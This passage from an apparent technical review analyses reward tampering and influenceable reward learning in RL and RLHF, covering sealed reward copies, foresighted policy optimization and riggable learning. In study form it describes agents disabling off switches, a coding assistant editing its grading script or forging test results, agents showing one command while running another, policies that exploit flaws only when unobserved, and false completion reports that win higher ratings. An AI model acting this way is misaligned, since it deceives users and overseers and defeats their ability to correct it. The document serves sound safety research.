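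In their later work, Everitt and colleagues leave the choice to the designers. The choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting users change it. Developers who use a learned reward model expect to find errors in it and retrain it, so the TI-ignoring design is usually better for them.

### Three assumptions and how they fail

Both designs assume that the reward function matters to the agent only as a way of scoring states. Everitt and colleagues divide this into three assumptions:

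| Assumption | Meaning | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function does not directly affect the state | Needed | Needed |
| Uninformative | The reward function does not help to predict the next state | Needed | Not needed |
| State-based | The reward for a future step depends on the state at that step, not on the reward function then in force | Needed | Needed |

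If all three assumptions hold, a TI-considering agent's only possible instrumental goal for the reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function if the first and third assumptions hold.

The privacy condition fails if others can see the reward function and react to it. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The coding assistant's script would fail the condition if the company automatically released any program with full marks. If the current reward function rewards released programs, editing the script would increase reward even under that function, because the edit gets the program released.

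The second assumption fails if changes to the reward function reveal something about the world. Suppose the assistant lowers the weight that the script gives to speed. If the developers restore it within the hour, a customer is probably waiting for a fast program, and the assistant can use that information. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason to experiment, because it plans as if it would never observe later reward functions.

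For the third, suppose today's script gives a bonus whenever the script in use at the time gives the program full marks. Scoring the future with today's script then doesn't help, because part of the score still comes from tomorrow's script. This could easily happen by accident if, for instance, the script loads its grading rules from a shared file every time it runs.

A reward function that punished tampering would also break the third assumption, but in a way designers might want. The 2016 paper considers punishing every self-modification but decides against relying on this, because some modifications are useful, such as those that make a program faster without changing what it does. It may be hard to write a rule that allows only the useful ones.

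Everitt and colleagues accept that many real systems won't fully satisfy the assumptions. They recommend checking, for each system, which assumptions fail and what the consequences are.

### Which learning algorithms ignore interference

The agents discussed so far plan with an explicit model of the world, which most trained systems don't do. But some ordinary learning algorithms behave like one design or the other. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what agents learn when something overrides their actions, such as a supervisor who stops them. Changing the reward function of a current-reward-function agent is closely parallel, because the change affects how the agent evaluates a plan only through the later actions it leads to.

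Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } R + \gamma\, Q(S',A')$$

$R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $S'$ the next state and $A'$ the next action. Q-learning assumes that the best next action will follow, even if a supervisor usually prevents it. Sarsa depends on whether $A'$ is the action the policy chose (virtual Sarsa) or the one that took place (empirical Sarsa).

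Suppose the direct route to a goal is worth 1, but a supervisor stops the agent on that route half the time. Disabling the off switch first takes longer, which lowers the value of the goal to 0.9. A Q-learning agent values the direct route at 1, so it leaves the switch alone, while an empirical Sarsa agent values that route at 0.5, so it disables the switch.

Langlois and Everitt tested both algorithms, virtual Sarsa and evolution strategies. Evolution strategies is a method that tries out variations of a policy and keeps those with the highest total reward. In one environment, the agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky, which gave a small reward but made many of its later actions random.

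| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The algorithms that did not interfere with the off switch also drank the whisky. The 2016 paper had proved the same trade-off, that an agent which ignores interference with its later actions also ignores damage to itself. Everitt and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some versions of Sarsa TI-considering.

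In a third environment, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting the agent do a real task, and stopped the agent if the policy exploited a flaw in the simulated task's reward. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that did the simulated task as intended and exploited the flaw in the real one. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor stopped it and it earned little reward. Langlois and Everitt write that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable here, because they make the flaw obvious.

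Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods on the score of a whole response or session. Within a session, these methods probably behave more like evolution strategies, because that score already includes the effect of any interference. If so, the algorithm wouldn't make language models TI-ignoring, and developers would have to get that property from the way they compute the score.

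Applying current-reward-function optimization to language models is an extrapolation. All of the evidence above comes from very small environments, and the convergence proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that learn while they act. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to training on stored data, but leave the details to later work. They name practical, scalable algorithms and empirical tests as the next step.

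### Scoring from a sealed copy

A developer could apply the principle to one round of training as follows:

1. Before the round, the developer copies the reward model, the scoring script and every file they load to a machine that the policy's tools cannot reach.
2. The policy works on its tasks, and a separate process records each session.
3. The sealed copy scores the recorded sessions.
4. The training algorithm updates the policy using only those scores.

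The policy may still edit the live script during a session, but no score in that round depends on the edit. In the formula, $k$ is the start of the round and $\Theta^R_k$ is the sealed copy. The developer's system does the scoring, so the policy needs neither a model of the world nor access to its reward function.

This comes close to the TI-ignoring design, because a session's score contains nothing from later rounds. A policy therefore gets no credit for either resisting or accepting a correction to the next reward model. A TI-considering version would have to estimate how each session changes the next reward model, how that model changes the policy, and how the current reward model would score the result.

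If training takes its rewards from the live script instead, the policy gets the reward $R(S_t;\Theta^R_t)$ of an ordinary agent. In an earlier example, the assistant gained 10 points by tampering, and training raised the probability of tampering from 1 in 10,000 to about one half. With a sealed copy, a session in which the script is edited gets the same reward as it would have without the edit. If the edit also takes time away from the task, the session gets less reward, and training makes tampering rarer.

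A sealed copy does little to reduce tampering that the policy already does for other reasons. The best policy under a KL penalty tampers with the same probability as the reference policy if tampering doesn't change the reward. If tampering lowers the reward by 0.05 points and $\beta$ is 0.1, its probability falls by only about 40%.

The training reward still affects a policy's behaviour after training ends. Everitt and colleagues point out that a policy with frozen parameters receives no reward but still acts as if it were maximising its training reward function. A model trained on a live script could therefore keep editing scripts in deployment, where nobody scores it.

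Selection between training runs can reintroduce the incentive for a policy to influence its own reward. Suppose a company trains several policies for five rounds, each with its own reward model, and keeps the policy with the highest final score. The winner may be the one whose outputs happened to inflate its reward model's scores the most, much as population-based training favoured agents that profited from their own earlier actions. Scoring all the candidates with the same sealed copy of the reward model, saved before the first round, would remove that advantage.

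*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also prevents a program from changing its utility function, by supplying the function from outside as read-only data. The paper adapts a self-improvement scheme for language models to match the Gödel machine. The scheme is a theoretical construction for proving that each self-modification is optimal, so it provides no evidence about how trained models behave.

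### The bounds within one round

With a sealed copy, the proxy stays fixed for the whole round even if the policy edits the live script. The reward drift is then zero, so the KL and chi-squared bounds apply again, with the policy at the start of the round as the reference. In the earlier example, the bound allowed an excess gain of 0.4, and tampering with the script added 0.49. A sealed copy would remove that 0.49, so the limit of 0.4 would hold again.

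However, the reward function's original errors remain. A policy can still overoptimize a reward model it cannot influence, as Gao and colleagues' policies did with frozen proxies. In the gridworld, the TI-considering agent fully protects its reward function, including the errors, and fills the goal area with rocks.

The bound also ends with the round. The next reward model learns from the policy's outputs, so a bias like the one towards flattery in the previous section can still grow from round to round, although no policy gains anything by causing it. (This is one argument for letting the policy take retraining into account, which the next section discusses.)

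### Inputs stay exposed

Sealing a copy of the reward function doesn't protect the inputs it reads. If the coding assistant forges the results file, the sealed copy reads the forged file and still awards the 10 points. Schmidhuber's machine has the same weakness, because its typical utility function adds up reward inputs from the environment. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem for the chess agent doesn't rule out this kind of tampering either. The agent won't replace its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report high rewards for games it hasn't won.

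The developer can check the results file by rerunning the tests on the recorded program. Many tasks have no such check, but Everitt and colleagues describe two general ways to make rewards harder to fake.

### Rewards based on the whole history

A history-based reward function takes as input all of the agent's observations and actions, not only the latest observation. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward function can remove the incentive for input tampering by giving reward only while the agent has done exactly what that policy would do. In the version of the gridworld with fake diamonds, it would reward an agent that takes one step up and one to the right and then stops.

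This proves that a suitable function exists, but a designer who could write it could program the policy directly and skip training. A useful reward function has to recognise both success, however the agent achieves it, and actions that would corrupt the evidence. Everitt and colleagues consider this difficult when the agent can influence how its observations relate to the task.

For the coding assistant, a grader could read every command in the session as well as the final results. It could see that the assistant wrote the results file by hand and refuse to count the file. This only works if the record of actions is accurate. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found transcripts in which agents had displayed one command while running another, which is why the separate recording process in step 2 matters.

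History-based rewards don't prevent changes to the reward function, because the old function can't penalise the agent once a new one has replaced it. But they work well with a sealed copy of the reward function, which stays in use for the whole round and can penalise a forged file whenever it reads the record.

### Rewards based on the agent's beliefs

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes that the agent infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute its utility from the state of that model. Faking an observation no longer directly raises the agent's utility, because an agent that knows the observation is fake does not change its belief about the world.

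In one of his two examples, a variable in the environment takes a new random value, true or false, every four steps. At each step the agent guesses the next value and gets 1 point for a correct guess. It can observe the variable and can also overwrite its own observation. If it leaves the observation alone, it knows the next value at three of every four steps and has an even chance at the fourth, averaging $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it keeps overwriting the observation, it has to guess blindly and averages 0.5. If the agent were instead rewarded for guesses that match its observations, it could get 1 point every time by overwriting them.

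Hibbard's agent avoids deluding itself because it needs information. It has to look at the variable only once every four steps, so overwriting its observation at the other three neither hurts nor helps it. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. He argues from examples and does not claim a proof for a broad class of agents.

The designer also has to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find matches for "John Smith" and for his health in its learned model. If it finds none, it fails or keeps looking. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that errors in the agent's model of the environment cause errors in the utility function, so an agent with a mistaken model can pursue the wrong outcome without tampering.

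*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) raises the further objection that some utility functions directly endorse self-delusion even when they depend on the state of the world. For instance, if utility is higher when a display shows a high number, an agent with perfectly accurate beliefs will still want to change the display.

Everitt and colleagues identify another problem: the meaning of a belief depends on the predictive model behind it. One model may represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$. If the agent switches from one model to the other but keeps the same reward function, the function rewards the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent may therefore have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, which could mean resisting further training. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the model,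 provided the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

Even then, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can game it by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is going well, because beliefs can't contain information that is missing from the history. The gridworld's observations do this. The agent starts with a clear view, and adding a fifth fake object clears its view again, so a model trained to predict observations predicts better if it tracks the real diamond. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, combining belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimization can remove the incentives for both input tampering and reward-function tampering.

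These conditions are hard to meet with language models. Their beliefs about a task, so far as they have them, are spread over the network's internal activity, and developers would need a reliable way to read them. Because the same parameters produce both these beliefs and the model's actions, rewarding the model for "believing" that the tests pass could change how it represents that belief without improving the program. For coding tasks, a grader that reads the full record and reruns the tests is probably more practical.

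## Whether the policy should account for its effect on the next reward model

Gauthier and colleagues argue that training should make a policy account for how its outputs change the next reward model. Their proposal looks like the opposite of current-reward-function optimization.

### A game in which the policy moves first

They model iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it. The policy leads by choosing its parameters $\theta$. The reward model follows, because the developers refit its parameters $\phi$ to labelled responses from that policy. In the simplest version every response has a numerical label $u(x,y)$, and refitting minimises

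$$\mathcal L(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\tfrac12\big(\hat r_\phi(x,y) - u(x,y)\big)^2\Big] + \Omega(\phi)$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the parameters small. Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the parameters that refitting produces, and $J(\theta,\phi)$ the usual RLHF objective, the average proxy score minus the KL penalty. A policy that takes the refitting into account maximises

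$$F(\theta) = J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

The game only approximates real training. It fits best when developers train the reward model nearly to convergence between policy updates.

### The steering gradient

A small change in $\theta$ affects $F$ directly, by changing what the policy writes, and indirectly, by changing the reward model. The chain rule separates the two:

$$\nabla_\theta F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J}_{\text{parameter steering}}$$

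The KL penalty does not depend on $\phi$, so $\nabla_\phi J$ is the average of $\nabla_\phi \hat r_\phi$ over the policy's responses. This gradient, written $g$, is the direction in which moving the reward model's parameters raises the policy's average score fastest.

The other factor follows from the fact that refitting ends at a minimum, where the slope of the loss is zero. Since $\nabla_\phi\mathcal L(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = 0$ for every $\theta$, differentiating with respect to $\theta$ gives

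$$H\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} + \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal L = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal L$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in $\phi$. The policy affects the loss only through how often it writes each response. Writing out $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal L$ on that basis turns the steering term into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle g,\, I(x,y)\rangle\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad I(x,y) = H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\hat r_\phi(x,y)\,\big(u(x,y)-\hat r_\phi(x,y)\big)$$

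The influence function $I$, a tool from statistics, gives the direction and rate at which the fitted parameters would move if the training data put slightly more weight on one response. The product $\langle g, I\rangle$ is the effect of that move on the policy's average score.

The steering term has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, with $\langle g,I\rangle$ in place of the reward. A policy that maximises $F$ therefore behaves as if its reward were

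$$\tilde r(x,y) = \hat r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \langle g, I(x,y)\rangle$$

Suppose a reward model can learn only one score, which it gives to every response. The policy writes two kinds of answer equally often, with labels 2 and 6, so the fitted score is 4 for both, and the ordinary gradient doesn't shift the policy toward either. But writing more of the first kind would lower the fitted score and writing more of the second would raise it, so $\langle g,I\rangle$ is $-2$ for the first and $+2$ for the second. Adding these to the fitted score gives effective rewards of 2 and 6, which match the labels.

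The same thing happens far more generally, although Gauthier and colleagues do not point it out. If the reward model's output includes a constant that refitting can adjust freely, a squared-error fit makes the average score equal the average label on the policy's own responses. $F$ is then the average label minus the KL penalty, and $\tilde r$ equals $u$. If the labels are the true reward, maximising $F$ optimises the true reward, no matter how crude the reward model is. This argument fails for pairwise comparisons, because adding a constant to every score leaves every comparison unchanged. For these, Gauthier and colleagues derive a steering term of the same form, with the reward model's overconfidence about a pair in place of its error on a single response.

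### Alignment collapse

Standard algorithms such as PPO omit the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this omission causes "alignment collapse", a cycle in which retraining reinforces the errors that a policy exploits.

The proof that standard training can settle in the wrong place concerns an idealised case. The policy picks a point $y$, the reward model scores it as $w\cdot y$, and the term $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y\|^2$ is subtracted in place of the KL penalty. The policy's best choice is $y = w/\beta$, which points in the same direction as $w$. Each update of the reward model then moves $w$ along $y$, so both stay on the line where they started. If the true optimum lies off that line, they never reach it.

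Under the conditions of the proof, the policy also overshoots the best point on the line. At that point, the reward model's score is still too low, so the update raises $w$, which moves the policy further out. Without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the reward model's parameters), the process stops where the score of the policy's output exactly matches its label. Every label in this example is correct, and the final reward model correctly scores the one response it is trained on, but it is wrong about which direction leads to a better response. This differs somewhat from the failure in their general description, since retraining here doesn't reinforce incorrect scores for the responses themselves.

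### Foresighted policy optimization

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the missing term back to the objective with a coefficient $\gamma$. Computing it exactly requires the inverse of $H$, which for a reward model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries. They make three simplifications. They replace $H$ with the identity matrix, replace the average gradient $g$ with the gradient of the response's own score, and use the current parameters instead of the refitted ones. What remains is

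$$\tilde R(x,y) = -\big(\hat r_\phi(x,y)-u(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi\hat r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2$$

The simplified adjustment for a response is proportional to how much its score would change if the reward model took one training step on that response. Overrated responses get a penalty and underrated ones get a bonus. The simplification ignores any effect that training on the response has on the scores of other responses.

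This "relaxed" version needs the true label of every response the policy considers, and a developer with those labels would have little need for a reward model. A second, "lookahead" version estimates the correction from the two most recent reward models. If the latest update lowered a response's score from 8 to 7.4, the response was probably overrated and may still be, so it gets a penalty. This estimate is rougher because the update usually came from training on other responses.

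### A ten-dimensional simulation

In the first test, the policy chooses a point in ten dimensions, and the true reward is a narrow peak of height 10. The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on the latest 50 samples. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while the policy with the relaxed correction converged to it. The result held across five random seeds.

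The comparison favours FPO because its correction contains the true reward, which is not available to the standard policy. Some of FPO's advantage may come from that information rather than from foresight.

Simpler changes also helped prevent collapse. With two layers of 256 units, the standard method largely avoided it. Enlarging the store of samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping every sample from the run brought the standard policy close to the peak. Wolf and colleagues likewise got their best results by pooling comparisons from all rounds. Collapse therefore seems to be mainly a problem for reward models that are too simple for the true reward or that forget old data.

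The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that refitting has a single solution that changes smoothly with the data. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points along a training run, and it failed at every one. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one that uses the inverse of $H$, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. The simplification therefore approximates the formula well in this setting, but the similarity doesn't show that the formula describes how the reward model would really respond, because the formula rests on the failed assumption.

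### A test with a small language model

The second test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, it wrote eight short answers to one prompt and trained on the answer with the highest score, including any correction. A frozen copy of the same model supplied the "true" preferences, which would come from people in a real system. Only the last layer of the reward model was trainable.

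Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO and standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO and standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| Relaxed FPO and lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

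The relaxed version, which had access to the true preferences, did clearly better than the other two. But those preferences measure the probability that the frozen Llama model assigns to an answer, and the policy started out as that same model. The correction may work partly by keeping the policy near its starting point, as a stronger KL penalty would. This version also declines to answer in some of Gauthier and colleagues' printed examples, which may have helped its score because the judge was told to penalize confident false statements.

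The lookahead version is the one developers could use in practice, but the evidence for it is weak. Its win rate is 52.5%, counting each tie as half a win. The reported one-sided $p$-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would roughly double it to 0.057. Each method was also trained only once, so the test does not account for chance differences between training runs. More encouragingly, the lookahead estimate agreed with the true preferences about 93% of the time on whether the reward model was overconfident or underconfident. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed with either version.

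All the training ran on a laptop, and Gauthier and colleagues describe the language-model experiment as a proof of concept.

### The apparent conflict with agents that ignore their influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the opposite approach. They call part of the environment "delicate" if designers can't easily specify a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Their examples include users' preferences and the physical implementation of a reward function. They train the agent on the return it would get if the delicate part developed as it would have after a default action. The agent's actual effect on the delicate part doesn't change this return, so the agent has no incentive to control that part.

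An agent with no incentive to influence the delicate part can still damage it by accident, so Farquhar and colleagues also require that part to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They note that earlier work on reward tampering implicitly relies on this condition.

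Alignment collapse is a case where the condition fails, because the standard policy degrades the next reward model despite having no incentive to change it. Hiding the policy's influence on the reward model from the policy protects against deliberate manipulation, while FPO protects against unintended damage. A reward model trained on users' ratings may be exposed to both.

### Why the correction needs honest labels

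FPO protects against careless damage only if the policy can't influence the labels. In the derivation above, $u(x,y)$ does not depend on $\theta$, so the policy determines which responses the raters see but not how the raters judge them. The same is true in the experiments, because the labels came from a fixed formula or a frozen model.

Suppose the coding assistant from earlier sections has fixed half of a bug. If it reports this honestly, the user will rate the work 5. If it claims that the fix is complete, the user will believe it and rate the work 10. The current reward model scores both reports at 8. Let the squared gradient norm be 2 for both reports, and let $\gamma$ be 0.5.

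| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Current proxy score | 8 | 8 |
| User's label | 5 | 10 |
| Correction, $0.5\times(\text{label}-8)\times 2$ | −3 | +2 |
| Effective score | 5 | 10 |

When the label is honest, the correction removes the 3 points by which the reward model overrates the work, as intended, but when the label is false, the same term rewards the policy for misleading the user. A standard policy would gain equally from either report in this round, whereas an FPO policy gains 5 points more from the false one. This case is an inference from the formula of Gauthier and colleagues, who do not consider it.

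The lookahead version has the same weakness. With a learning rate of 0.1, a training step on the honest label would lower the score from 8 to 7.4, while a step on the inflated label would instead raise it to 8.4. That increase would count as evidence under this method that the reward model had underrated the report.

The exact version does no better, because when $F$ equals the average label minus the KL penalty, the policy gains one point for each point it adds to the average label, whether it does better work or persuades the raters to expect less. In the vocabulary of Krueger and colleagues, the steering term reveals an incentive to change the raters that ordinary training would usually hide. Gauthier and colleagues themselves note that sycophancy is an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model into overrating it.

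No simple change of objective seems to solve this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what an AI should optimise when it can change people's preferences. Each definition either may allow undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be practical.

FPO is therefore easiest to defend when the labels come from a source the policy can't influence, such as graders who rerun the tests. If the labels come from the product's users, it is safer to respond to collapse first with a larger reward model and a full history of comparisons, because these give the policy no new incentive to influence anyone.

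### Related two-level formulations

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order of the game, so the designer chooses the reward first and the policy responds with its best behaviour. The designer's gradient then includes how the policy will react to a change in the reward. In simulated robot tasks, this cut the number of samples needed by up to 63%. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applies the same order to language models. It uses the explicit formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to combine the designer's and the policy's problems into one objective, which avoids inverting a large matrix.

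Here the reward learner is the one that looks ahead, and it can also exploit this. Both methods are designed to predict preferences well on data the policy generates. In principle, they can succeed by learning the preferences or by moving the policy towards pairs that are easy to predict. The 2023 review *Performative Prediction* calls these mechanisms learning and steering.

Both methods also assume that the policy has no effect on how people judge a given pair. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) relaxes SAIL's assumption that its labels are reliable by optimising for the worst source of preferences within a set distance of the expected one. This allows for some error in the labels, including error the policy causes, but only if the policy can't shift the raters' preferences beyond that distance.

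## Learning a reward the agent cannot steer

A policy trained with foresight can gain by steering its next reward model. A current-reward-function agent that ignores later updates has no incentive to do this, but it also can't prepare for them. In principle, an agent can plan for updates without gaining anything by steering them. Whether this holds depends on how the agent learns its reward function.

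### Riggable and uninfluenceable processes

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. In its running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function $R_B$ is easier to satisfy and gives 10 points, while the doctor function $R_D$ gives 1.

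In the formal version, a history $h$ is the complete record of the agent's actions and observations. An environment $\mu$ determines what the agent observes after each action, and $\xi$ is the agent's prior over environments. A learning process $\rho$ gives each candidate reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ after each complete history. The average reward function after $h$ is then

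$$e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

The process is unriggable if, from any point in a history, the expected final value of $e_\rho$ is the same under every policy, and riggable otherwise.

Uninfluenceability is a stronger condition, under which learning only reveals facts about the environment. It requires a rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

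The agent's actions affect what it finds out about its environment, but not which environment it is in. The child's learning process can fall into any of the three categories, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent independently says either career with equal probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
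| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the middle case, each answer has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask decides the career.

Everitt and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" more loosely, for a process whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does. This is closer to unriggability. A chess example shows why the difference matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for the two sides. Each function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but after a swap the agent gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning.

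Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments has the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. However, an agent can still learn the wrong reward from an uninfluenceable process. For the child in the middle row, the matching uninfluenceable process assigns $1.5R_B - 0.5R_D$, a function neither parent would endorse, to the environment where both parents would say "banker".

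Uninfluenceability does restore the fixed-proxy assumption. Substituting its definition into the agent's expected score gives

$$\sum_\mu P(\mu\mid\xi)\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi,\mu}\big[e_\eta(\mu)(h)\big]$$

where $e_\eta(\mu)$ is the average reward function that $\eta$ assigns to $\mu$. Within any one environment, the same function scores every policy. The reward drift is then zero, and the KL and chi-squared bounds can apply to the error of that function. Unriggability does not guarantee this. If the coin is going to land heads, the chess agent still gets one reward function by swapping and another by leaving them alone.

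### A loss under every candidate reward

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother subtracts 1 point under both reward functions.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the banker function | 9 | 10 |
| Score under the doctor function | 0 | 1 |
| Function the child learns | Banker | Doctor |
| Score the child receives | 9 | 1 |

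Asking the mother scores 1 point lower whichever reward function is right. The child asks her anyway because it then learns the easier function, which adds a drift of 9 points and leaves a net gain of 8. The child would still ask her if the real loss were any amount below 9 points.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the optimal agent for an unriggable process never does it, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions (by an affine map, which preserves weighted averages) would make the optimal agent do it. So if a riggable process causes no certain loss, that is because of the particular rewards it is learning about.

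They tested the example in a small gridworld with Q-learning. The banker function gave 10 points for money, the doctor function gave 1 point for a stethoscope, and each step subtracted 0.1. They compared an agent that adopted the first answer it heard with one whose reward function was whatever the mother would say if asked.

When the first agent knew that the mother would say "banker", it walked to her and back before collecting the money. It scored 9.5, while the second agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", the first agent avoided asking. Without an answer it weighted the two functions equally, so it valued going straight for the money at 4.9. Doing so scored −0.1 under the doctor function, while the second agent scored 0.9. A coding assistant that expects a user to want thorough tests could fail in the same way by not asking.

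In the unriggable case, with independent answers, the first agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points. By the mother's standard, it earned 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the second agent. This comparison depends on treating the mother as right.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Iterated RLHF is therefore at risk of being rigged. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers would have to decide much more in advance, including what counts as asking someone a question.

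### Learning the intended reward directly

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such a process. In the first, direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function $\Theta^R_*$ as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. For each future that it considers, the agent uses Bayes' rule to predict what it would believe after seeing all the states, actions and feedback in that future. It then scores each state $S_t$ by

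$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(S_t;\Theta^R_*)\mid \text{all states, actions and feedback}\big]$$

A programmer could easily make the mistake of scoring every future with the agent's current best guess about the reward. The agent would then plan as if it would never learn more, like a current-reward-function agent that ignores later updates.

In the rocks-and-diamonds world, a direct learning agent that trusts the user visits them as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. If it initially thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, delivering either is worth 0 per step on average. After the visit, a diamond is worth 1 per step. The agent gains nothing by stepping on the parameter tiles, because they no longer define its reward.

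This requires a correct likelihood, meaning the probability of each piece of feedback under each possible intended reward. The agent never observes the intended reward, so within the model it can't learn the likelihood from data, and the designers have to specify it. They could assume that users act roughly rationally to get what they want, but that assumption does not hold for feedback the agent has tampered with.

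For example, suppose the coding assistant assigns equal probability to a user wanting short code or thorough tests, and short code is easier to write. Under the designers' likelihood, the user approves of short code with probability 0.9 if they want it and 0.1 if they don't. From experience, the assistant also predicts that after a persuasive argument for short code, 90% of users approve of it whatever they wanted before. Under a correct likelihood, approval after such an argument would be no evidence, and the assistant's belief would stay at 50%. The designers' rule instead moves the belief to 90% after approval and 10% after disapproval. Arguing for short code therefore raises the assistant's expected belief that the user wants it from 50% to $0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.1 = 82\%$.

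The learning process is then riggable again. The assistant's predictions and updates come from different probabilities, so it can expect to move its belief in a chosen direction, which a consistent Bayesian agent cannot do. A wrong likelihood can also cause the opposite error, making the assistant dismiss a correct update as uninformative.

### The reward that a safe policy would have produced

The second construction uses a counterfactual, a prediction of what would have happened under different conditions. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write there in an hour, the agent can write its own. If they tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing its own gives it no evidence of what that person would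 have written. Armstrong and colleagues prove that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable in this way.

In the version of Everitt and colleagues, the designers choose a safe policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ that should have little influence on the user. The agent maximises

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta^R_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state that its actions really produce, and $\tilde\Theta^R_t$ is the reward function that would have been in force if it had followed the safe policy.

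In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections predicts that, had it followed this policy, the user would have set the function to reward diamonds. It therefore collects diamonds, even if its actual reward function still favours rocks.

The designers don't have to specify a likelihood for feedback. But the agent must be able to learn how users update the reward function, and that update process must be the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Farquhar and colleagues treat this construction as a special case of their path-specific objectives, with the reward function as the delicate part of the environment.

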